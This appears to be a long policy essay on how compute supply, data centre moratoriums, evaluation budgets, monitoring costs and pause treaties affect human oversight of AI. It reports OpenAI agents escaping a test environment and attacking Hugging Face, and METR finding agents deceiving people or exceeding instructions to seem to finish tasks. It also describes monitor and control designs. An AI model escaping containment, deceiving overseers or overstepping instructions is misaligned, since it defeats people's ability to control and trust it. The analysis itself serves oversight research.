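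A county in Maryland adopted a two-year data center moratorium in July, and *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, 2026) reported similar proposals in October. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported in July, four months before the midterm elections, that a national moratorium had little support in Congress.

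State politicians used to compete for data centres. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted almost 400 new state and federal bills on data centres in twelve months. Of the bills in the 2026 sessions, 11% would create or increase incentives for developers, down from 32% in an earlier count. Bernard, who tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, attributes the change to the effects of data centres on the environment and nearby residents, and to a wider backlash against AI. Many residents live near the new sites. Kauf counted 21 large AI data centres that American developers were building, and all but two were no more than 65 kilometres from a city of 100,000 people or more.

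The worry that data centres will raise electricity bills is reasonable in some places. Where a region has spare power plants, a new customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs. Where supply is tight, the region has to pay for new plants and lines, and the IEA warns that data centres make this more likely because they are large and arrive quickly. Their power use is also hard to predict, so a utility might build too much and leave other customers with the cost.

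Supporters can make a good case for a temporary pause on data centre construction. It gives officials time to decide who should pay for new power plants and lines before developers have committed billions of dollars. Several governments have paused construction before while grid operators worked through a backlog of requests. Singapore stopped approving new projects in 2019 and later invited applications for only 200 megawatts. A pause is also easy to enforce, because states and counties already issue the permits and a gigawatt data centre is hard to hide.

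### What a ban would do for oversight

A ban on new data centres is a slow way to give people more time to oversee AI. In a hypothetical case, every country bans new projects from January 2027 but lets developers finish those already started. Building takes two years, so construction continues until January 2029. Without the ban, the world's AI compute would triple each year. Once construction ends, compute grows only because owners replace old chips with ones that are 40% more efficient.

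| January | Compute without the ban (2027 = 1) | Compute with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1 |
| 2028 | 3 | 3 |
| 2029 | 9 | 9 |
| 2030 | 27 | 13 |
| 2031 | 81 | 18 |

The ban has no effect on compute for two years. If testers found the first sign of a dangerous ability in early 2027 and had twelve months for oversight, that time would run out a year before the ban affected compute. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would also be too early for the ban to help.

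Real moratoriums are far weaker than this because developers can move. At least 37 American states offered tax incentives for data centres in late 2025, and developers have proposed almost 10 gigawatts of projects in the Middle East. SemiAnalysis argues that moratoriums have less impact than people think. The industry's bigger worry is that the idea will spread. In *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, Long and Webb (2026) reported fears that New York's pause would embolden Democrats in other states.

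A ban also doesn't distinguish between uses of compute. A company with fewer chips than it wanted would decide for itself what to cut. During the shortage of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their customers, but there was little sign that they cut research. A ban might have the same effect, at least at first, and it could also leave outside safety researchers with fewer chips to rent. The think tank IFP objects that a ban would slow AI research but also stop people from using new compute to solve other problems. Turner Lee and West argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments still need to hold the companies accountable.

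Supporters could reply that a late effect is better than none. In the hypothetical case, the ban cuts compute by half in 2030 and by more than three quarters in 2031, which could give people much more time if the most dangerous systems arrive then. The ban might also slow developers sooner by making lenders less willing to finance data centres. By 2030 the leading developers may already be using most of the world's AI compute, so they would find it harder than they would today to replace the lost compute by renting.

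## What testing and monitoring cost in compute

Overseers need the same kind of chips as developers, because testers have to run a model to find out what it can do, and companies increasingly use AI to monitor other AI. Cheap compute makes testing and monitoring more affordable. But it also lets companies run more agents that need monitoring, and lets customers draw out abilities that testers didn't see before a model's release.

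The largest developers can easily afford the compute for thorough tests, but independent testers often depend on those developers for compute. For both, the work that people have to do is probably the slowest part of oversight.

### How a small test budget hides what a model can do

Testers usually limit the number of tokens an agent can use on each task. *More compute, more capability* reports how frontier models' scores changed as Britain's AISI raised that limit, in tests covering cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare.

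About 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. On software engineering tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. Extra tokens did not help on a healthcare test, where scores levelled off within the usual budget. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program and fixing the errors.

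A fixed token budget is most misleading on long tasks. AISI compared 78 of its own tasks with 211 of METR's and found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have recorded only failures.

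The token budget for testing also affects how close a danger appears to be. On cybersecurity tasks, the best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. That difference is about 2.8 doublings, and the institute had earlier estimated from tests with the smaller budget that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, testers using the smaller budget would first see a 14-hour horizon about 13 months after testers using the larger one. That delay is longer than the twelve-month oversight window in the earlier example.

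Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Among models released over the past year, progress was about 60% faster when the institute measured it with the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9. Officials who planned around the low-budget figures would underestimate both the models' current capabilities and their rate of improvement, and so overestimate how much time they had.

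### What a test suite costs

The cost of running a set of tests is

cost = number of tasks × runs of each task × tokens per run × price per token

If a task that takes a person 20 hours uses 30 million tokens, and token use rises in proportion to task length, then each hour of human work corresponds to 1.5 million tokens. The table shows the cost of a hypothetical suite of 50 tasks at an assumed price of $2 per million tokens.

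| Length of each task | Tokens per run | Cost with 10 runs of each task | Cost with 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.5 million | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| 20 hours | 30 million | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| 160 hours (a month of work) | 240 million | $240,000 | $2,400,000 |

Testing long tasks could cost much more. AISI says that week-long work takes billions of tokens, far more than this calculation implies. At a billion tokens per run, running each of 50 tasks ten times would cost $1 million.

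Testers need many runs because a model may do something dangerous only occasionally. If the behavior appears in 1% of attempts, ten runs have about a 10% chance of revealing it, a hundred have a 63% chance, and about 300 have a 95% chance.

Even the most expensive suite in the table would cost Anthropic only about as much as it spends on compute in half an hour, at its July to September 2026 rate. By contrast, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, an outside evaluator, is funded by donations and uses tokens supplied by AI companies for its evaluations and research. If compute became more expensive, independent testers would probably depend even more on the companies they assess.

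Test costs also rise as models improve. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, testers need tasks nearly six times as long after a year, and at a constant token price the test suite costs nearly six times as much. The falling price of AI output doesn't offset this increase, because testers have to use the newest models. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones, and to find the smallest budget that gives a useful answer by checking whether a model can complete harder tasks with more tokens.

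### How much compute goes to safety

In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how it divides its compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its agents. The compute figures in this table come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, and the other figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

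| What Anthropic measured | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research and development compute used for safety work | 13 to 20 July | about 6% |
| Share of the same compute used for AI-driven research and development | 13 to 20 July | about 12% |
| Share of research and development work that AI leads, with people only supervising | August | about 26% |
| Share of agents' decisions that a real-time monitor blocked | August | about 0.002% |
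| Flagged transcripts that people review | Each week | about 50 of 100,000 |

For every operation Anthropic used for safety work, it used about 16 for other research and development. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute does not measure the company's total safety effort. A researcher can, for example, spend a week studying a model's behaviour and use very little compute. The share would be more informative if it were reported over time, because one week's figure cannot show whether safety work is keeping up as the company's compute grows.

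To estimate how much work AI leads, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged how automated it was. Cheap inference makes a survey of this size practical. However, Anthropic is using its own AI to measure its reliance on AI, and the two models could make the same mistakes.

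Anthropic argues that compute is one of the easiest parts of AI research for outsiders to verify (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Some proposals would therefore regulate how companies divide their compute, including the one described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives no comparable figure for safety. It reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. This figure measures effort, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, which is a share of the work.

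In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised share.

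Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would have become a much smaller share of the company's total. If that total grew fourfold each year, 20% of the mid-2023 stock would be only 0.3% of the stock three years later. A promise of 20% of the company's compute each year would have grown with the total, but would also have become far more expensive.

### Monitoring more and more agents

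In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. Automated detectors that use little compute check all of the activity the system covers and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators that use more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. At that rate, a company with 120,000 chips for its agents and their monitors would use 20,000 of them for monitoring, and could run a sixth fewer agents than it could without monitoring.

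According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI told reporters that it would not pass this cost on to customers, but it did not say how much of its total compute it monitors. The effect on the company as a whole could therefore be much smaller than 20%.

Cheaper compute would lower the cost of monitoring each agent, but companies would probably run more agents. If a company used four times as many agents in the same way, it would need four times as much compute for monitoring, and the overhead would still be 20%. A company whose total compute had also grown fourfold would easily have enough.

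Human reviewers are harder to add. If reviewing a transcript takes an hour, Anthropic would need about 2,500 full-time reviewers to read all 100,000 that its system flags each week. Four times as many agents would require 10,000 reviewers. The company keeps the workload manageable by having people read only the 50 most urgent transcripts, but it then depends on AI to rank the other 99,950 correctly. More compute can improve that ranking, and people can check a sample of it.

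Safety restrictions can also shift compute to other models instead of freeing it for oversight. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, and limited Astra to more secure research environments. The following week, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but the number used for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The company gained some time to secure its riskiest model, while total compute in this part of its research hardly changed.

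Abundant compute could help safety more if AI did the research. Anthropic tested this on the problem of how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the performance gap between a strong model trained with a weak supervisor's feedback and one trained with perfect feedback. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, which cost $18,000.

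This research cost $22.50 per hour of agent work, so it would still be affordable if compute cost several times as much. It also suited AI unusually well because the researchers could score every attempt with a number. Many questions in safety research can't be scored this way, such as whether a model would behave differently if it were sure nobody was testing it. Agents might produce many plausible answers to these questions, and people would then have to work out which to trust.

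### More compute after release

A model can become more capable after release if users run it with more compute than its testers did. Suppose testers allow 50 million tokens per task, which costs $100 at $2 per million. A user willing to spend $1,000 on an important task can give the model ten times as many tokens, or twenty times as many if the price later halves. The original test could then understate the danger even though nobody had changed the model. A developer can retest and restrict the models it hosts, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

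Using more compute at inference makes AI harder to regulate, according to Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Using ten times more inference compute on a task can improve performance about as much as using three to ten times more pre-training compute, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. At that rate, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and given 100 times its usual inference compute could perform like one trained with roughly 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>. The European Union's AI Act applies additional rules to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so those rules could miss the model trained with less compute.

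But reliance on inference also has advantages for oversight. If a model needs 100 times more compute per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of it, which limits its immediate effect on the world. The first AI systems to match human professionals might cost more than the professionals. Ord suggests that safety researchers could then study these systems, and show them to policymakers, before companies use them widely.

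The price of compute determines how long an AI system would remain more expensive than a professional. If the AI costs ten times as much and its price falls tenfold each year, the two cost the same after 12 months. If the price falls fivefold each year, it takes 17 months. Expensive compute would therefore give overseers more time to study the system before it spread through the economy.

High inference costs might not delay the most important use, however, which is developers using AI for their own research. A tenth of the people in OpenAI's research organisation already use more than $7,000 of tokens a day at list prices. A developer that thinks an expensive AI researcher will help it build the next model may use one long before other companies can afford to. Ord also warns that developers could use large amounts of inference compute internally to produce training data for new models. Outsiders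 would then know less about the best systems, and progress could speed up without showing in released products.

### Work that more chips cannot speed up

Some testing takes time even with unlimited chips. A tester can run a hundred attempts at once, but within each attempt the agent often has to finish one step before it starts the next. If an agent processes 1,000 tokens a second, a run of a billion tokens takes about 12 days, and adding chips to run more attempts in parallel does not shorten it.

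Interpreting test results also takes human work. METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take skilled programmers, and the newsletter Understanding AI describes one task that took them about eight hours. If five people each had to complete 50 week-long tasks, the timing alone would take 250 weeks of skilled work, or nearly five years for one person.

High scores also need checking. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents often deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. AI can help find such cases, but deciding whether an ambiguous result is a serious warning takes strategic judgement, and the same report found that agents were much weaker at this than at work that is easy to verify.

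OpenAI's monitoring systems leave important decisions to people. When one system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In a separate system for long-running sessions, the monitor can pause the session, and the user then decides whether to continue. Faster chips could produce the alert sooner, but staff would still need time to understand it.

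Correcting a problem can take much longer than finding it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments. Engineers had to review each type of work separately before it could resume. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

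Evidence from real use can take even longer to collect. A company may need months of ordinary use to learn whether a safeguard works for millions of customers. Simulations can reveal some failures earlier, but only the kinds their designers thought to simulate.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). More compute for safety would let researchers test more ideas, but it would not guarantee a solution before the next model arrived.

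## Pausing AI research while computing capacity keeps growing

A pause in AI research would give people more time to test AI systems and make them safer. But if factories kept making chips during the pause, developers could use the larger supply to advance much faster once research resumed, leaving people less time to react. Researchers call this buildup of unused computing capacity a compute overhang.

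In two papers from late 2026, the economist Li Gan models how growing compute affects a pause in AI research. As compute grows, a developer who wants to use the pause for safety research loses less by waiting, but a treaty becomes harder to sustain because a country that cheats can catch up sooner. Both effects follow from simple arithmetic and hold under a wide range of assumptions, but Gan's dates and probabilities rest on guesses.

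### The overhang argument and the main replies

OpenAI argued in early 2023 that reaching AGI sooner could lead to a slower takeoff because less spare compute would have built up. People who want a slowdown also take this argument seriously. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Kokotajlo and Rodriguez, 2026), an interview about his group's proposal for a long slowdown, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that if a slowdown deal collapsed, developers might resume with 10 or even 100 times more compute.

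The argument assumes that compute would keep growing during a pause. Chipmakers build factories to meet expected demand, and much of that demand comes from research, which uses most of Anthropic's compute. A long ban on research would therefore probably reduce investment in chips, but it would not end it, because customers would still want to use existing models. Data centres already under construction would also still open.

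A contributor to the blog of the research group AI Impacts expects that many other technologies never develop an overhang, because their bottleneck is research on the technology itself, which a pause also stops. AI could be an exception if its bottleneck is compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

The argument also depends on developers being able to turn extra chips into faster progress. Some experiments have to happen in sequence because researchers need the results of one model before they can design the next. If takeoff required five consecutive three-month training runs, it would last at least 15 months, however many chips had piled up. But a large stock of chips would allow a single enormous training run, and runs like that caused most of the fastest takeoffs in Davidson's model.

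### How much faster progress could become

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models one developer during takeoff. Takeoff starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The speed of progress is

*dF*/*dt* = φ(*F*) × (*x* × *K*)<sup>ε</sup>

*F* is the capability of the best model, which rises from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. *K* is the developer's total compute, and *x* is the share of it used for capability research. Research productivity, φ(*F*), rises tenfold during takeoff because more capable AI is better at research. The exponent ε is the elasticity of research speed with respect to research compute. Gan sets it to one half, so four times as much research compute doubles the speed.

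Compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer uses half of its compute for capability research, and takeoff lasts 18 months. Progress is slow at first, and the second half of the capability range takes only about three months.

Suppose the developer stops capability research for a year at the start, then goes back to using half its compute for that research. By then it has four times as much compute, and takeoff lasts about 11 months. The pause therefore delays the end of takeoff by only about five months. The second half of the capability range, where Gan puts three quarters of the danger, takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9. People get an extra year to prepare, but less time to react to what they see during takeoff.

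The table applies the same equation to longer pauses. The last column uses a growth rate of 2.25 times a year, which AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected for the world's AI compute up to the end of 2027. Both columns assume takeoff would last 18 months without a pause.

| Length of pause | Takeoff afterwards, if compute grows 4 times a year (months) | Takeoff afterwards, if compute grows 2.25 times a year (months) |
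|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 |
| 1 year | 11.2 | 13.1 |
| 2 years | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| 5 years | 1.0 | 3.1 |

Gan's rate is close to the recent growth rate of the leading developers' compute, but it is probably too high for a long pause. Demand for chips would weaken, and larger projects take longer to build, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues. The one-month takeoff after a five-year pause is also unrealistic, because a single large training run can take more than a month. The equation sets no minimum time for an experiment, so it exaggerates the overhang after long pauses.

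### Repeating the same path with less compute

The developer does not have to use all of its new chips for capability research. After a year, one eighth of its compute is as much as one half was before:

½ × *K* = ⅛ × 4*K*

If the developer uses only that eighth of its compute, it reaches every level of capability exactly one year late and at the original speed. It can use the remaining seven eighths for other work. This result depends only on how fast compute grows, not on the elasticity or on how dangerous AI is. If compute grew 2.25 times a year, the developer would need 22% of its compute instead of 12.5%.

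However, someone has to hold the developer to the smaller share. A competitive company would be tempted to go back to using half of its compute, and takeoff would then last 11 months.

Gan estimates how much the freed compute could reduce the risk of catastrophe, defined as permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk comes from simply having a capable model and accumulates each month. The rest comes from advancing to a more capable model. Safety research reduces both kinds. When the developer uses 5% of its compute for safety, each month of work removes 8.3% of all later risk. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so using 20 times as much makes safety research only 2.7 times as fast.

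In the most cautious plan, the developer uses all its compute for safety research for a year. It then repeats its original path, with one eighth of its compute for capability research and the rest for safety. The risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

These two figures are based on different assumptions about how productive safety research is. The 75% is for the main scenario, while the 8% is for a case in which safety research is only 69% as productive. With the main scenario's productivity, the plan's risk is 2%.

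Gan focuses on the 69% case because it is the lowest safety-research productivity at which the plan can meet two limits: risk stays below about 5% a month, and no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake. Without safety research, merely having the final model would carry a monthly hazard about 57 times the risk ceiling. Reducing the hazard to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings, each of which takes 2.9 months with all compute on safety, for a total of about 17 months. The developer has 30 months, so no plan could meet both limits if safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed. Gan does not know whether any plan could meet them between 57% and 69%.

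Customers would get no service for 30 months under the cautious plan. They would lose all of the service's value over two years but only 13% over five, because AI would be far more useful by the end of the five years. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling anyway, but a company with no customers would struggle to pay for more chips.

In a milder and more realistic plan, the developer spends 7.5 months on safety research, then uses 21% of its compute for capability research, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. Customers lose 4.1% of their service over five years, but about half of it over the first two. The risk is 8% if safety research is as productive as in the main scenario.

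In Gan's model, an overhang can reduce risk. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a one-year pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points, because the developer would catch up quickly afterwards and spend less time at each dangerous level of capability.

This result depends on the assumption that advancing quickly is no more dangerous than advancing slowly over the same distance. Suppose instead that the monthly risk rises with the square of the speed. Doubling the speed then quadruples the monthly risk and halves the number of months, so the total risk doubles. Gan acknowledges this limit. It matters a great deal for human oversight because the model leaves out the fact that people have less time to notice and correct a problem when progress is fast.

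### Why a treaty gets harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same progress equation to two countries that agree to stop capability research for three years. One country is six months behind the other. If it secretly resumed research at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. It would need more than six because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes.

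Both countries keep adding chips during the treaty, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster.

| Month of the treaty in which cheating starts | Months needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

The leader has to detect the programme and respond within that time. Nothing seems to change to outside observers, because the leader's best model remains just as far ahead.

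Gan then asks how long both countries would choose to keep the treaty. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts its own research and both are back in a race. With a probability *p* of being caught in time, cheating does not pay if

3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* ≤ 2.5

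The probability must therefore be at least 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep the probability that high, so monitoring costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the treaty. At Gan's assumed cost, they can afford enough monitoring only while the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months. It falls below that in month 18.9.

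| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would keep the treaty |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worth starting |
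| Takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months | 19.1 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can afford twice as much of it, and a catch-up time of 3.45 months is enough. The treaty does not collapse in month 31.8. By then it has just over four months left, so a cheater could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. Gan's analysis stops at that point.

Joint safety research helps by making the treaty more valuable. Gan's simulations suggest that it would cut the remaining risk under a three-year treaty by about a third. In the main example, this lowers the risk of catastrophe under the treaty from 10% to 6.8% and raises each country's payoff to about 2.6. Countries are then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, so 5.44 months is enough.

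This kind of deterrence is weak. If inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time, cheating succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to pay for, even at the start.

### Which results survive other assumptions

Both papers take their main inputs from the AI Futures Project, including the 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk. These inputs are judgements, and some other estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%.

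Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Gan estimated the effect from the AI Futures Project's guess that a system of outside risk assessments and limits would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, and treated that system as equivalent to a one-year pause. Pausing lowers the risk in the model partly because Gan assumed it would, so the model is useful for comparing plans but is not evidence that safety research would succeed.

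Gan also modeled safety research in ten different ways. A one-year pause devoted partly to safety lowered the risk in all of them, by 21 to 68 percentage points, even though the developer afterwards went back to using half of its compute for capability research. The reduction was smallest in the version where safety research was a quarter as productive.

Safety research might also advance capability. The AI Futures Project thinks it is probably impossible to solve alignment without some algorithmic progress as a side effect, according to a discussion under the announcement of its plan. When Gan assumed that a fifth of the compute used for safety also sped up capability research, the pause lowered the risk by 49 points instead of 55.

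The cautious plan is more fragile because it does much of its safety research on the earliest and weakest models. If only half of that knowledge still applies by the end of takeoff, safety research has to be slightly more productive than in the main scenario for the plan to achieve both promised results. Slower compute growth does much less damage. If compute doubled once a year, the developer would need a quarter of its compute to repeat the original path, but because of diminishing returns, safety research would slow by only about 6% during that phase.

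In every version of Gan's treaty model that includes time to catch up, that time shrinks. The date when the treaty stops being worthwhile varies much more between versions. Gan says that some of the values in the example are not based on evidence. When the model uses the 80% risk that the simulations give for a race, the treaty works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart its own research. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the treaty stops being worthwhile almost immediately, because there is less to gain from cooperating.

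The treaty would last longer if compute grew more slowly. Gan's formula for two equally advanced countries assumes that a cheater needs a year's worth of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead. Under this formula, the treaty lasts until month 12.4 if compute grows fourfold each year, and until about month 19 if it grows 2.25-fold.

Catching up may also not be enough to make cheating worthwhile. In Gan's simulation, a leader that does not respond and restarts on schedule after three years still completes takeoff first, in month 39.6. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it for military advantage.

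The benefit of the treaty depends on whether the first country to complete takeoff can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can, a two-year treaty leaves a 7% risk of catastrophe. If it can't, the risk is 79%, which is still lower than the 99% for a race under the same assumption.

### The "AI 2040: Plan A" pause

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that its authors recommend but do not predict. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI advance slowly, pause development when it reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. Axios' *First look* quotes Kokotajlo as saying the delay would give society "more time to prepare and more time to solve the various problems".

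In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the two countries would check on each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through customer records and the power use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. These would all go into data centres that the other country could inspect. The project calculates that a government that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion with those chips.

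Compute would keep growing during the pause. AI systems would do most of the world's work, and countries would trade compute permits to keep their economies from more than doubling each year. The AI Futures Project prefers progress to come from more chips rather than better algorithms because chips are easier to take away.

Gan presents Plan A as an agreement that must pass the treaty test. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, more than three times the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. But the two numbers are not directly comparable, because Gan's treaty freezes AI near the start of takeoff, while Plan A freezes it at the level where Gan's model ends. Plan A also aims to let several countries reach the same level of AI, and in Gan's model, countries that are more alike have less time to respond to cheating.

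Other parts of Plan A would slow a cheater down. A cheater in Gan's model can use its whole national programme, but a secret programme under Plan A would have only the hidden chips. With an elasticity of one half, 1.5% of the compute gives about 12% of the research speed. If inspectors controlled every new chip, the hidden stock would not grow. Monitoring might also be cheap. Kokotajlo and Rodriguez estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Gan measures monitoring costs in the same abstract units as the payoffs, so it is unclear whether that is cheap enough.

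The bigger danger is a country that openly breaks the deal and takes control of its own inspected data centres. With 10 times more compute than when the deal began, its research would be about three times as fast, and with 100 times more, it would be 10 times as fast. If a twelve-month oversight window shrank in proportion, it would last about four months in the first case and five weeks in the second.

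Kokotajlo proposes destroying the data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. Alternatively, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's without starting a world war. Compute would then return to its level before the deal.

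Destroying the data centres would remove most of the overhang, but developers would keep what they had learned about algorithms in the meantime. The threat might also be hard to carry out, because a president who destroyed the data centres would also destroy much of the country's income. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036, and the rest depend on payments funded by AI.

Alexander doubts that the pause could last for many decades, because arms control agreements often collapse and a hidden programme would eventually succeed. Better chips and algorithms might also one day let someone train dangerous AI on a university's computers.

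The AI Futures Project gives Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance. Kokotajlo had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it by the time he discussed it on a Lawfare podcast. He thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15% even if they did adopt it.

### What limiting chip production would change

Governments could also prevent an overhang by limiting chip production. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter proposed a version called "Plan A*", which would allow algorithms to improve but tightly restrict the supply of compute, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years. Another wanted the United States and China to destroy many existing chips, along with the chip factories and the machines that equip them, and estimated that rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years.

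In Gan's treaty model, a secret programme that starts later takes less time to catch up only because compute grows. If the countries froze their compute, catching up would take equally long whenever the cheating began. With Gan's numbers, it would take about 15 months instead of 12, because the cheater would gain no chips in the meantime.

A freeze would also remove the advantage of waiting, because a developer that paused for a year would still need half of its compute to repeat its original path. By Gan's formula, safety research during that phase would be about 20% slower than if compute doubled every six months. That is a small loss in exchange for a treaty that lasts longer, but customers would pay more because the supply of AI services would stop growing with the supply of chips.

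The AI Futures Project's main objection to dismantling chips is that it would make secret programmes more dangerous. Under Plan A, a country with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little, because everyone else would have far more. If the rest of the world had dismantled its chips, the same 100,000 might be enough for a decisive lead, especially if the programme also made its algorithms 10 or 100 times as efficient. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the industry replied that most chips wear out after about five years, and that countries willing to destroy their own factories would watch closely for cheating.

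They also disagreed about what governments can control. Plan A relies on regulators to slow the development of better algorithms. The same commenter doubted that regulators could slow it by more than half, since they would have to judge which of many small improvements were dangerous, whereas inspectors can count factories and chips. Another participant thought that a treaty that allowed little AI would waste the time it gained, because capable AI systems could use those years to work on alignment.

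A limit on chips would not stop effective compute from growing if algorithms kept improving. A country whose secret discoveries made its algorithms three times as efficient each year would gain almost as much effective compute as in Gan's scenario, where its chips quadruple. Such discoveries would probably be harder to make with a fixed supply of compute for experiments, so limiting chips should still slow that growth.

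## Rules that shift compute from AI research to other uses

Governments could limit how much compute AI companies use to make their models more capable, rather than restrict the total supply by banning data centres or limiting chip production. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours this kind of limit over data-centre moratoriums, taxes on AI output and six-month pauses in training.

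Several groups worked out detailed versions of these rules in the second half of 2026. The rules would give people more time to oversee AI, but less than the size of the cuts suggests. For example, if a company's compute doubles every six months, a fixed cap that removes 70% of its research compute delays progress by at most about ten months.

### The July 2026 letter and four options

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. According to IFP, the letter depends on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would bring serious risks, and that preparing to slow down is a good response. IFP found empirical support for the first claim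 and mostly qualitative arguments for the other two.

The letter did not say how to slow AI down. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four options.

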